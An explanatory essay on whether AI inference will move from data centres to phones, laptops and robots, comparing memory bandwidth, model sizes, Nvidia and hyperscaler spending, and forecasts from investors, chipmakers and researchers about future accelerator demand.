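# Will AI move from data centres to phones, laptops and robots, and what would that do to chip demand?

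## Where AI runs now and what it needs to run

On-device AI is artificial intelligence that runs on the user's own phone, laptop, car or robot. It is still less common than AI that runs in data centres, which are buildings that house thousands of servers. When someone asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini a question, their phone or laptop does very little of the computing. It sends the question over the internet to a data centre and displays the answer that comes back. The servers there contain accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on accelerators and the buildings and power supplies around them.

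That spending is based on the expectation that the heavy work will stay in data centres. Some investors, founders and researchers expect much of it to move to devices that run on a few watts. Who is right depends largely on a few physical quantities, mainly how large a model is and how fast a chip can read it from memory.

### One request, answered in two places

Suppose a phone's owner asks it to boil down a long email thread, 3,000 words of it, to about 150 words.

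Usually, the phone's main processor gathers the text and encrypts it, and the modem sends it to a data centre. There, a server's ordinary processor splits the text into tokens, the fragments of words that a language model handles. This thread comes to about 4,000 tokens. The server passes them to an accelerator that already holds the model in its memory or, for the largest models, to a group of accelerators that each hold a part. In the first phase, called prefill, the accelerators process all the tokens of the emails together. In the second, called decoding, they produce the summary one token at a time. Each new token takes another pass through the model, so a 150-word summary needs about 200 passes. The server streams the summary to the phone as the accelerators produce it, and the phone displays it.

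When the phone answers by itself, the same steps happen on one small chip. The A20 Pro, the processor in the iPhone 18 Pro, combines a six-core central processor, a seven-core graphics processor and 32 Neural Engine cores, which accelerate AI models (Apple, 2026). Other makers call this kind of accelerator an NPU, or neural processing unit. The central processor cuts the emails into tokens, the Neural Engine or the graphics processor does the prefill and the decoding, and the model sits in the phone's ordinary memory alongside any open apps. The emails never leave the phone, and the feature works without a signal. But running the model uses battery power, and the model has to be far smaller than the one in the data centre.

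Small models on phones can be quick. Futurum Group's *Is Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 the Benchmark for Next-Gen Flagship Phones?* puts the peak local speed of Qualcomm's 2025 flagship phone chip at 220 tokens a second, enough to write the summary in about a second. Only a very small model could reach that speed on a phone.

### The terms

Before any user sends a request, *training* sets a model's parameters by running the model over large amounts of data and correcting its errors. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens and used more than 16,000 accelerators to train the largest.

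*Inference* means running the finished model to produce answers or actions, such as the email summary, and it happens every time someone uses the model. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study of how much work small models can do on local hardware, describes inference growing from billions of requests a day to trillions.

A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. AI providers generally charge by the token, and engineers measure speed in tokens per second.

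*Parameters*, also called weights, are the numbers that make up a trained model. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the parameters alone fill 16 GB of memory.

*Active parameters* are the ones the chip reads to produce one token, and in many recent models they are a small part of the total. Saad-Falcon and colleagues count a model as local if it has at most 20 billion active parameters, and they set frontier cloud models at 100 billion parameters or more. They use active parameters because these govern the time and power an answer takes, while the total governs only whether the model fits in memory.

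A *mixture of experts* model stores more parameters than it uses for each token. Its parameters are divided into groups, and a small component inside the model picks a few groups for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, has 47 billion parameters and uses about 12.9 billion of them at a time. The other 34 billion must still be kept in memory, because the next token may need different groups.

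*Quantization* stores each parameter with fewer bits. This usually reduces accuracy only slightly if the model keeps at least four bits per parameter. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, has about 120 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they would take 240 GB, more memory than any laptop has. At 4 bits they take about 60 GB, which fits in the 128 GB of a high-end Apple computer. Mixtral at 4 bits takes 23.5 GB, which just fits in the 24 GB of one of the older workstation cards in the Stanford study but leaves almost no room for the text of the conversation, which must also be held in memory.

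*Memory bandwidth* is how much data a chip can read from memory each second. It limits how fast a model answers because the chip has to read the active parameters again for every token. In the Stanford study, bandwidth ranged from 546 GB a second on Apple's M4 Max to 8,000 GB a second on an Nvidia data-centre chip.

*High-bandwidth memory* (HBM) makes the higher figure possible. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stacks right beside the processor, with thousands of connections between them. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 accelerator has 192 GB of HBM.

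*LPDDR* is the cheaper, low-power memory in phones, laptops and most robots. Apple says the A20 Pro has 50% more memory bandwidth than its predecessor but gives no absolute figure. Notebookcheck's *Apple A20 Pro debuts with 7-core GPU, 32-core Neural Engine* links the increase to leaks describing a 96-bit memory connection, up from 64 bits. At 9.6 billion transfers a second, a common speed for LPDDR, a 96-bit connection would provide about 115 GB a second.

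*Batching* means serving many users' requests together on one chip. It saves money because each reading of the parameters produces a token for every user in the batch. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran their cloud baseline in batches of 16 to imitate a working data centre. A phone usually runs a batch of one because it has only one owner.

### Five classes of device

The table compares an example of each class of hardware. Prices are the makers' launch prices in US dollars, except for the B200. Nvidia publishes no list price for that chip, so the table uses the range that chief executive Jensen Huang gave for Blackwell chips in 2024.

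| Class | Example and year | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | iPhone 18 Pro (2026) | No official figure | About 115 GB/s (estimate) | A few watts (no official figure) | From $1,199 |
| Laptop | MacBook Pro with M4 Max (2024) | Up to 128 GB LPDDR | Up to 546 GB/s | Up to 145 W for the same chip in a desktop Mac | From $3,199 |
| Desktop with a gaming GPU | Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 (2025) | 32 GB GDDR7 | 1,792 GB/s | 575 W, card only | $1,999, card only |
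| Robot computer | Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor developer kit (2025) | 128 GB LPDDR | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W | $3,499 |
| Data-centre accelerator | Nvidia Blackwell B200 (2024) | 192 GB HBM | 8,000 GB/s | Up to 1,000 W | $30,000–40,000 |

Apple has already announced the next generation, M6, and Nvidia has begun to ship systems with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. But the gaps between classes of device are much wider than the gaps between generations. A B200 reads its memory about 70 times faster than the phone.

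The classes in the middle trade memory capacity against speed. The RTX 5090 gaming card has fast GDDR7 memory, but too little of it to hold GPT-OSS-120B even at 4 bits. The robot computer has enough memory for two copies of that model, but reads its memory at less than a sixth of the gaming card's speed. A buyer who wants both capacity and speed ends up close to the price and power draw of a data-centre chip.

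Phone makers are working on fitting larger models on their devices. In September 2026 Qualcomm, which supplies the processors for many high-end Android phones, announced an NPU with hardware for mixture-of-experts models. According to Android Authority, the company says the NPU will run models of up to 30 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes 15 GB, about the entire memory of a well-equipped phone. Either the phone will need more memory than most have, or it will have to keep some of the experts in the slower storage used for photos and apps.

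### What already runs on devices

Apple, Google and Microsoft all ship products that divide the work, and all three keep the most demanding part of it on servers.

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, uses models on the device together with Private Cloud Compute, a server system designed to keep users' data private. The operating system, rather than the user, decides where each task runs, and outside developers can also build on Apple's on-device models (Mitchell, 2026, *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*). Live translation of calls and messages, which Apple introduced in 2025, runs entirely on the phone. A footnote to Apple's announcement of the iPhone 18 Pro lists more ambitious features that rely on server models and therefore have daily limits: Siri AI (the new version of the assistant), the intelligent photo-editing tools, the image generator Image Playground,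 and the cloud models that users can call from the automation app Shortcuts. Apple plans to charge for use beyond the limits. Because Apple has no need to ration computing on a device the customer has already bought, the limits are a fair guide to where the expensive work takes place. The phone's new method of proving that a photograph is authentic also sends the sensor's data to Private Cloud Compute for processing.

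On Android, a small Google model called Gemini Nano has run on Pixel phones since 2023. It summarises recordings, suggests replies and, on newer phones, flags signs of fraud during a call. In May 2026 Google announced more features that depend on models on the phone. Google has a financial interest in this because it pays nothing for computing done on a customer's hardware. But the new features need more memory and processing power than most Android phones have, and Google offered them first on its most advanced devices. Questions to the main Gemini assistant still go to Google's servers.

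In 2024 Microsoft introduced Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows machines that need at least 16 GB of memory and an NPU capable of 40 trillion operations a second. On these machines Windows translates live captions, adjusts the user's image in video calls and runs Recall, a searchable record of what has been on the screen, without sending the data off the device. The Copilot chatbot, despite the shared name, runs in Microsoft's data centres.

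PC makers would like the local share to grow. At the Computex trade fair in Taipei in June 2026, Intel and the AI search company Perplexity presented software agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) that do some of their work on the PC and pass harder steps to cloud models. Mitchell notes that Intel's obvious commercial interest in this arrangement does not make the argument for it wrong. An agent that reads files and email all day produces far more tokens than a person who asks a few questions, so sending everything to a server costs more. He also says memory is the biggest constraint on running useful models locally.

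### The money at stake

Revenue at Nvidia, the largest seller of accelerators, is the best single measure of the market. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Data-centre revenue was 110% higher than a year earlier, and four quarters at that level would total about $430 billion. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing, Nvidia reports the remaining $8.2 billion, from everything it sells outside data centres, as "Edge Computing", and this revenue grew by 42% over the year. The data-centre business, which would lose from a move to devices, is therefore thirteen times as large as the business that would gain, and it is growing faster.

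In the same filing, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, which is a week longer than usual, and assumed no sales of data-centre computing chips to China. Its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion during the quarter the filing covers. Nvidia's revenue only approximates the size of the accelerator market, because it includes networking equipment and complete systems but leaves out rivals' chips and those that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

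More than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, $60.1 billion, came from what it calls hyperscale customers, the companies with the largest data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) finds that capital spending by four of them, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, came to over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before. Their forecasts for the whole of 2026 add up to $720–740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

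Not all of this money goes on chips. Amazon's total also covers warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the quarter. At Google, about 65% of spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. The sums are large enough to strain even these companies. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion, and Amazon's and Google's turned negative. The companies report no shortage of customers so far, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that demand still exceeds supply. Google's accounts give its servers a useful life of six years, so a machine it installed in the autumn of 2026 is meant to stay in use until 2032.

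## The case that AI will move from data centres to devices

A server expected to run for six years earns money only while people keep sending it requests. Some investors and founders doubt that people will send as many as the data-centre builders expect. Investors call this the "edge AI bear case". *Edge* means computing near the user, and a bear case is an account of how an investment could lose money.

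The argument is that small models and the chips in phones and laptops keep improving, and most of what people ask of AI does not need the best model available. When a device answers a request, the AI provider pays nothing for the computing. On this view, requests will gradually move from data centres to devices, and the companies that built the data centres will have accelerators they cannot fully use.

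### Link by link

Avanika Narayan and Jon Saad-Falcon, the Stanford doctoral students who led the *Intelligence per Watt* study, think the first steps of this argument already hold. In *Maximizing intelligence per watt*, an interview with the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, Saad-Falcon was asked what has to be true technically for local AI to take off, and he answered that "current trends just need to continue". Narayan's evidence is that a model with 8 billion parameters now matches the quality of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model takes 4 GB, which a good phone can hold. Saad-Falcon also warned that efficiency doesn't improve by itself, though people think it does. Engineers had to find the ideas that made transistors cheap, and he expects AI to need several more such ideas.

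Even Nvidia is selling to people who want to run models at home or at their desks. *The AI Overkill Era* (Siegler, 2026) interprets its RTX Spark systems for PCs as a bet on local inference. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in late 2025 that a phone would run AI "just fine all by itself in a few years". He reasoned that last year's AI is good enough for nearly everybody, though he still wants frontier AI for national leadership. The investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives quotes Huang's remark about phones in *The "Edge AI" Bear Case* and points out that he has good reason not to believe it, because the companies with the most to lose are his biggest customers.

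Siegler makes the same point about offices. He writes that most workflows never strictly needed frontier models, and that rising bills are now pushing companies to act on that. Users' choices are also some evidence. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published the share of ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model each day. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The share had just risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. About three quarters of Plus subscribers therefore still did not use one on a given day, although both shares were rising fast.

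Saad-Falcon claims that most people could not tell a 30-billion-parameter open model from a top frontier model on everyday tasks. That is plausible for answers a person reads one at a time, but it applies less to agents, because small differences in reliability multiply over a long job. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish fifty steps without a mistake about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% for a model that gets each step right 95% of the time.

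The cost link is simple, because the phone's owner pays for both the chip and the electricity. The saving has become more tempting as AI companies move from flat subscriptions to charging by use. But the people who make this argument often run two different savings together. Narayan says that a large company spending $1 million on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could spend $20,000 on it and shift the rest to something cheaper. Her advice on how to start is to send the requests to Fireworks or Together, firms that run open-weight models on servers in data centres. Anthropic loses revenue in that case, while the work stays on data-centre accelerators, only fewer of them. Mitchell likewise counts companies' own server rooms and private clouds as part of the shift to "local" AI, and those rooms need accelerators as well. (Together also took part in the Stanford study, and it has a commercial interest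 in people choosing open models.)

The last link, idle capacity, has the least evidence behind it. According to 李's article *小模型本地部署“抢走”云端算力需求，万亿美元数据中心资本开支面临考验*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies tried to supply some in September 2026. They used a "congestion index" from Swerve Research Technologies, which tracks how long requests wait in the queue for Anthropic's servers. By that index, use of the servers in September was 26% below its peak in January and February. The analysts compared this with the $990 billion that Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft are expected to spend on capital investment in 2027, and warned that some data centres could become stranded assets.

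Queues can shorten because there are fewer customers or more servers, and Anthropic had been buying a lot of capacity, including through a three-year, $45 billion contract with SpaceX. Jefferies also treats reports that Meta discussed renting up to $10 billion of capacity to Anthropic as a sign that big companies have computing to spare, but they are at least as much a sign that Anthropic wanted more. Nothing in the index shows that any missing requests went to laptops.

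### How far each of them goes

The version of this case that investors quote most comes from Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management. On the podcast *Invest Like the Best* in December 2025, he called edge AI the "one really obvious bear case" for computing demand. He said that within three years, a bigger and bulkier phone with enough memory would probably run a pruned version of a model such as Gemini 5 or Grok 4 (one without the parameters that contribute least) at 30 to 60 tokens a second, with some loss of battery life. He said using the model would then be free.

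At that speed the phone would write 22 to 45 words a second, five to ten times as fast as most people read. The case then depends on whether a model that Baker put at "a 115 IQ" is "good enough". He thought Apple's strategy was to answer what it can on the phone and send the rest to "god models" in the cloud. He feared only two things as much as this shift to devices, or more: that models would stop improving with scale, and that superintelligent AI would earn little money.

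Baker never forecast this shift, and by May 2026 he was "probably less worried about an edge AI bear case", according to *Gavin Baker on Orbital Compute, TSMC, and Frontier Models*, The Transcript Desk's transcript of his next appearance. The transcript puts the line under the host's name, but it is part of Baker's argument that people will use as much computing as anyone can build.

Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of Perplexity, told the YouTube host Prakhar Gupta that the biggest threat to a data centre is intelligence "packed locally on a chip" in the user's device (Mukesh, 2026, *'The Biggest Threat Is...'*). If that happens, he said, it makes no sense to spend $500 billion or $5 trillion on centralised computing. He called it a "$10 trillion question", according to Benzinga's *Perplexity CEO Says On-Device AI Threatens Data Centers*, and expected Apple to have a "massive advantage",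 with Qualcomm and makers of phones and PCs also gaining. He expected local AI to reach MacBooks and iPads before phones.

Most headlines left out Srinivas's condition that a model must be both small enough to run efficiently on a computer and able to finish tasks reliably. He said nobody had yet shipped one. By June 2026 he was talking about systems that combine local and cloud computing, as iTech Post's *Perplexity's AI Vision Could Turn Your Laptop Into a Personal Data Center* (2026) describes. Perplexity has a financial stake in this because it would save money on every request its customers' laptops handled.

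Klement (2026) makes the strongest claim, in *If this is true, the hyperscalers are toast*. If the Stanford results are right, he writes, "we will hardly need any data centres", and the largest cloud companies are wasting hundreds of billions of dollars. He relies on the study's results for chat, which he says still makes up the vast majority of requests. But the number of requests is a poor measure of computing. If nine out of ten requests moved to devices, and the tenth was a long agent task that took fifty times as much computing as each of the others, data centres would lose 90% of the requests but only about 15% of the computing. They would also still have to train the models that the devices run.

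In *Nature is Laughing at the AI Build Out*, Mark Maunder compares AI hardware with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. One of the three gaming cards in his basement, with the computer around it, draws 800 watts and cannot run anything close to the best models. He concludes that engineers can still cut power and cost a great deal, and that today's builders are wrong to assume future models will need as much power as current ones. He expects computers of every kind to host models that rival human intelligence, and he thinks investors may have put too much money into data centres and the power for them. He still expects "extraordinarily powerful models for specialized tasks" to remain a big business in the cloud.

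Baker's scenario and Maunder's differ most in timing. Baker spoke of three years, which is within the working life of a server installed today. Maunder expects the cost of hosting AI to plummet over three decades, in sudden steps. An accelerator bought in 2026 will be scrapped long before the end of that period, so only an early drop would hurt its owner. Nvidia's data-centre sales were $51.2 billion a quarter when Maunder wrote, and have since more than doubled.

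### If the devices also learn

Srinivas also imagined a model that watches what its owner does, adapts, and gradually takes over repeated tasks. "That's your intelligence. You own it. It's your brain," he said. If devices did this, some training would move out of the data centre along with inference.

Engineers call the missing ability continual learning, a model's lasting improvement from experience after its release. Baker said in May 2026 that a person learns from putting a hand in a fire once, but a model has to do it a million times, and then its designers have to build a fire into the next training run. Much of what AI products now offer as memory consists of notes that the software around the model saves and includes with later requests, without changing the model's parameters.

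If AI learned on the device, the AI companies would lose training material as well as computing work. In his December interview, Baker explained that the leading laboratories have begun to train their models on answers that many users like when they ask similar questions. Phones that learned privately would not send this material to the laboratories.

Giving every user a personal model would reduce the savings from batching, which depend on many users sharing the same parameters, unless engineers could confine the personal part to a small add-on to a shared model. A personal model is also harder to leave than a rented one. Saad-Falcon says that customers of today's AI companies can switch by changing the address their software sends requests to.

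Even in this version, the first and largest stage of training stays in data centres. Baker talks of up to 200,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation accelerators working in step on one model, and no collection of phones resembles that. Devices would take over the later learning, but each would have to learn separately what a shared model learns once for everybody. Pooling what they learn would solve that problem, but somebody would have to run the pool. Baker said that people in the field seem confident that continual learning is close, and that it would bring a "really fast takeoff", meaning a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in ability. He did not connect continual learning with phones.

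### Mainframes, PCs and the cloud

Many of these forecasters point to the shift from mainframes, the large central computers that a whole company or university shared, to personal devices. Maunder compares today's AI to the IBM 7090, a 1959 computer that filled 2,500 square feet, and says that a modern phone has 21 million times its processing power. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, wrote in August 2026: "Mainframes became personal. So will your data center." He attributes the shift to efficiency. For decades, computing per watt doubled about every year and a half, a pattern called Koomey's law, until a laptop could do what had once needed a mainframe. He expects the same of AI, citing the Stanford finding that local models can already answer 89% of everyday queries as well as a frontier model.

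His own figures suggest a slower move to devices. Over the past 15 years graphics chips have doubled their efficiency only every 2.7 years, which multiplies it about 47 times, compared with about a thousand times at the old pace. Tunguz replies that models are improving too, and that between 2023 and 2025 better models contributed more than better chips (a factor of 3.1 against 1.7). Better models don't have to wait for new factories, but data centres can run the same improved small models. Tunguz also accepts that data-centre chips still get about 40% more out of a watt than local ones, and he leaves long reasoning, the hardest technical subjects and large parallel jobs to the cloud.

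The work that moved to PCs in the 1980s was mostly work one person did alone, such as typing documents and building budgets in a spreadsheet. It didn't need anyone else's data, and PCs responded at once, while shared machines made users wait. Bank ledgers and airline bookings stayed on central computers because thousands of people had to see the same record, and some still run on mainframes. Even so, the companies that sold central computers suffered. IBM, which dominated mainframes, lost about $8 billion in 1993.

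Much of the work then moved back to central computers. From the 2000s, companies replaced their own email servers and customer databases with services rented from cloud providers, and individuals moved their documents and photographs to the cloud. Baker gives two reasons in Invest Like the Best. Cloud software is always up to date, and people can reach it from any device. He recalls that by about 2013 it seemed ridiculous for a startup to buy its own servers, and that large companies began to follow about five years later. Shared editing and automatic backup also encouraged the move. A lack of computing power on the desk cannot explain it, because the PCs of 2013 were far faster than those of 1985.

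On that record, fast local chips let people run more at home, but other considerations determine what they actually run there. Dictation, live translation and summarising one's own email resemble typing a letter. An agent that works through a company's files overnight, with several colleagues checking the results, is closer to the bank ledger. However, cost favours devices more with AI than with email. Cloud email costs so little per user that Google can give it away and fund it with advertising, whereas an AI answer costs enough that Apple limits how many each customer can get from its servers each day.

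Data centres also grew by taking on work that PCs had never done, such as web search, social networks and streaming video. Tunguz leaves this out, though it may matter more to chip demand than any work that moved between PCs and data centres.

### The forecast of 2023 and 2024

Investors were already hearing similar predictions in 2024. In January, Gartner's *Emerging Tech Impact Radar* (2024) described better hardware and software as helping more complex AI work move to the edge. In July, Gartner's *Emerging Tech* (2024) predicted "an explosion in edge AI use cases". T0@st, writing for the hardware site TechPowerUp, reported a prediction by EdgeCortix, which designs edge AI chips, that 2024 would be a watershed for edge AI. Gartner's analysts were predicting more uses for AI on devices, which doesn't necessarily mean less work in data centres.

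Nilesh Jasani, an investor who took the stronger claim seriously, later recalled the "palpable hum of excitement" about on-device AI in late 2023 and early 2024. Then, as now, supporters argued that data would stay private, answers would come without delay, and nobody would need to rent a distant supercomputer. Jasani admitted that the forecast was wrong, according to the newsletter MBI Deep Dives. Apple's iPhone 16 and Samsung's latest Galaxy phones worked much like their predecessors. Their new AI features were things like better autocorrect, image editing and dictation, and many still relied on the cloud. When the newsletter's author was buying an "AI PC", the salesperson insisted that conversations with Copilot stayed on the machine, but they did not.

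One reason for the disappointment is that frontier models began to use far more computing for each answer when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable reasoning model, and AI shares fell sharply because investors concluded that the world would need fewer chips. Maunder still treats that scare as a sign of what is to come. Baker remembers that the price of renting accelerators in Amazon's Asian data centres had already doubled by the day of the crash.

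The usual reply is that the forecast was early, a possibility MBI Deep Dives also raises. Tunguz's figures give this some support, with the best local model matching a frontier model on 23.2% of queries in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. An idea that was unworkable in 2023 could therefore be reasonable in 2025. Still, anyone can defend a missed forecast by moving its date, and Srinivas gives no date.

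Baker did give a date, the end of 2028. Of his two conditions, speed looks easier to meet, since phones already run very small models faster than he asked. Being "good enough" is harder because users' standards rise as the best models improve. In May 2026 Baker said that Gemini 3.1 Pro had astonished him when Google released it, but that he now found it "intolerable".

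## The case that data centres will keep most of the work

If people lose patience with a model as soon as a better one appears, as Baker did, phones can improve every year and still not be used for the work their owners care about most. Two forecasts are consistent with this. Some people expect devices to take the quick, private and offline tasks, data centres to take the rest, and both to grow. Others expect devices to answer a great many requests but nearly all the computing to stay in data centres, because the work people pay most for, long reasoning and agents, needs the largest models and hardware that many users share.

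### Devices and data centres both grow

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team and later the investment firm AI Fund, predicted in late 2023 that AI on laptops and phones would grow significantly, which he admitted went against conventional wisdom. In *Why AI Will Move to Edge Devices* (Ng, 2023), he gave three reasons why most AI ran in data centres. The most powerful models had more than 100 billion parameters, which take up at least 100 GB of memory even at 8 bits each. Software companies preferred selling subscriptions to selling a program once, and running the software as a service also gave them customers' data and made upgrades easy. Many developers had only learned to build for the cloud. Better phones remove only the first of these obstacles.

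Ng still expected growth on devices. He regularly ran models of 1 to 10 billion parameters on his laptop, sometimes on flights without Wi-Fi, and saw no need for a 175-billion-parameter model with broad general knowledge to check his grammar. He also thought that younger users and many companies were becoming more protective of their data. He never suggested that data centres would shrink. His forecast that both would grow has held up so far, but it could hold even if devices lost share to data centres. Nvidia's sales outside data centres have grown, but more slowly than its data-centre sales.

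Cristiano Amon, the chief executive of Qualcomm, has given the most detailed account of how devices and data centres would divide the work. At a UBS conference in December 2025, an analyst asked him whether the model would sit on the phone. Amon said no, and then objected to the question. He called the smartphone the most cloud-connected device in the world and said that people soon give up on it in airplane mode. He added that it still does a lot of its own processing (LSEG, transcript of *Qualcomm Inc at UBS Global Technology and AI Conference*, 2025).

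Amon divides the work mainly by how quickly a response is needed. He says the models that interpret what a user sees, hears and says must be on the device because "latency is unforgiving" (latency is the response delay). Qualcomm had by then announced a chip that runs a 1-billion-parameter model inside the frame of a pair of glasses. One of its customers in India makes glasses that let the wearer pay a bill by looking at a QR code. The glasses can recognise the code by themselves, but the payment has to go through the national payment system. Amon said AI companies already design their models with a cloud component and an edge component, citing Google's Gemini and OpenAI's open-weight model.

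Amon also expects phones to run small models constantly, at very low power, to keep track of what is happening around the owner. That could add to the work of data centres, because a model that follows its owner's messages, calendar and surroundings all day will send more requests to a large model than the owner would by typing questions. Smartphones also increased the load on data centres in the 2010s, when hundreds of millions of people began to carry apps that depended on servers. Amon did not draw this conclusion, but it is the strongest reason to think that better devices will lead to bigger data centres.

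His forecast hasn't changed much since. In January 2026 TMTPost, a Chinese business site, reported his prediction that devices would handle fast responses and work with the cloud on more complex reasoning, and that this might begin to happen within the year. In September, at Qualcomm's Snapdragon Summit, he called the cloud-or-edge debate meaningless. *다음 물결은 로컬AI* (안, 2026), a Korean report of the event, also covers another speaker, Ramin Hasani, who runs Liquid AI, which builds models for devices. Hasani called local AI the next wave and wants his company's models on half of the world's devices by 2029. Even he expects a combination of cloud and local computing, though he thinks the cloud gets too much of the attention.

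By October Amon was describing a larger role for devices. He told the podcaster Alex Heath that some leading AI companies want phones to run a model of at least 100 billion parameters by 2028, and to run it almost all the time. *Qualcomm's CEO says AI companies want phones running 100-billion-parameter models by 2028* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would not name the companies. At 4 bits per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model takes 50 GB of memory, about three times what a well-equipped phone has today. Elon Musk replied on X that the problem is the supply of memory. But Amon also said that some work would stay in the cloud. He thinks the phone's advantage is that it holds the owner's personal information and the apps that an agent has to operate.

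Huang told Rogan, in remarks quoted by MBI Deep Dives, that phones run "yesterday's AI", which is always somewhat behind, and that their owners don't much mind. His point was that every country will have good AI, which depends on phones being capable. His argument doesn't show how many people will keep paying for today's AI, which buyers of data-centre accelerators need to know.

None of these forecasters gives a figure for the split. A data-centre owner could easily cope if devices did 5% of the world's AI computing but might be in serious trouble if they did 50%, and both would count as a division of labour. Amon may be right that "cloud or edge" is a poor question for someone designing a phone, but investors need to know the proportions.

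### Where the computing goes

The concentration forecast gives proportions, and its technical basis goes back at least to 2023. *On Device AI* (Patel and Wisdom, 2023), published that May by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that servers have the advantage because of batching, which means processing many requests together. For example, Google ran PaLM, then its largest language model, on 64 accelerators for 256 requests at a time. Each reading of a parameter therefore served 256 answers, compared with one on a phone.

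Sharing memory among users matters because memory is expensive. Patel and Wisdom put high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at nearly half the manufacturing cost of a server chip such as Nvidia's H100. The memory in phones and laptops costs about a quarter as much per gigabyte, but a phone's owner has nobody to share it with. Batching, or processing many users' requests together, has limits because each user's next token has to wait for everybody else's. Even with 256 requests at once, PaLM used only 40% of its chips' arithmetic capacity. Google raised that to 76%, but the answer then took 85 seconds.

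Some of the essay is out of date. Patel and Wisdom calculated that the iPhone 14 could run a model of at most about 4 billion parameters, at 4 bits each, while keeping up with an average reader. The same calculation with the estimated bandwidth of this year's iPhone 18 Pro gives about 14 billion. They also wrote that laptops and smartphones could never run models on the scale of GPT-4, even with five more years of hardware improvements. They may well be right about model size on phones. But smaller models have since improved, and Narayan now rates an 8-billion-parameter model as equal to GPT-4, so a phone can give answers close to those GPT-4 gave in 2023 with less memory. The argument about sharing still stands, because batching also makes small models cheaper to serve.

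People who now expect AI to stay concentrated in data centres put more weight on the kind of work than on the size of the model. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, distinguishes "answer inference", which gives a person a reply, from "agentic inference", which carries out a task. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) predicts that agentic inference will be by far the largest market and answer inference relatively small. Human attention limits the demand for answers, Thompson reasons, because people ask only so many questions and can read only so much. A person still defines the work of today's coding agents and checks the result, but once computers direct other computers, he argues, the amount of work will depend on how much computing there is. If he is right, a phone that writes faster than its owner can read could meet all of that owner's demand for answers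 and still make little difference to total demand for computing.

Agents also need a lot of memory. To produce each token, the chip reads the model's parameters and the KV cache, a running record of the job so far that grows with every token. For the smallest Llama 3.1 model, at its maximum input of about 128,000 tokens, the cache takes about 17 GB at 16 bits per number, four times as much as the model's parameters at 4 bits. Engineers can compress the cache, but an agent that reads a company's files will fill a phone's memory long before it fills a server's.

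Thompson doesn't compare devices with data centres, but part of his argument also supports running agents on devices. Nobody is waiting for an agent that works overnight, so slower, cheaper memory and merely adequate chips would do, and he expects cloud companies to find them attractive. But a laptop plugged in overnight can also do some of that work, as long as it has enough memory. His argument also implies that agents could keep nearly all the computing in data centres and still reduce what the owners pay Nvidia, though investors tend to treat data centres' share of the work and Nvidia's sales as one question. Thompson expects Nvidia's current designs to go on dominating training.

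Another weakness is that a long job contains many easy steps. An agent that books a trip has to read a confirmation email and fill in a form, and a small model may be able to do both. If steps like these take up most of an agent's computing, software could run them on the device and reserve the large model for planning, as Intel and Perplexity proposed in Taipei.

A company that relies on chat subscriptions could lose much of its revenue to phones while data-centre accelerators stay almost as busy as before. MBI Deep Dives suspects that most ChatGPT requests still call for quick, reflexive thinking ("System 1"), while Anthropic aims almost entirely at slow, deliberate thinking ("System 2"). Quick answers can be very profitable because they cost so little to serve, but it will be hard to charge for them once phones provide them for free.

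### Phones and servers compete for memory

In *Machines that think* (Bosch, 2026), published in September, Jan Bosch, a Dutch professor who also directs a research centre, described edge AI as "arriving everywhere and mattering very little". To show that the hardware is arriving, he cites a forecast by the research firm Counterpoint that 45% of the smartphones shipped in 2026 will be able to run generative AI, up from 36% the year before. To show that it matters little, he cites the consultancy Deloitte, which expected inference to make up about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026 and almost all of that to happen in large data centres or on companies' own servers. Deloitte's figures are predictions for the year and don't measure where the computing actually happened.

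Bosch argues that memory limits AI on phones, and rejects the usual explanation that small models aren't good enough yet but will improve with time. Memory already accounts for 15–20% of the cost of the parts in a mid-range phone. A manufacturer can put a fast NPU in such a phone, but it can't add 8 GB of memory without raising the price. The same few companies make the memory for phones and the HBM for accelerators, in the same factories and on the same silicon wafers. As data centres buy more HBM, phones get less memory at higher prices. A move to devices would therefore have to compete with data centres for memory.

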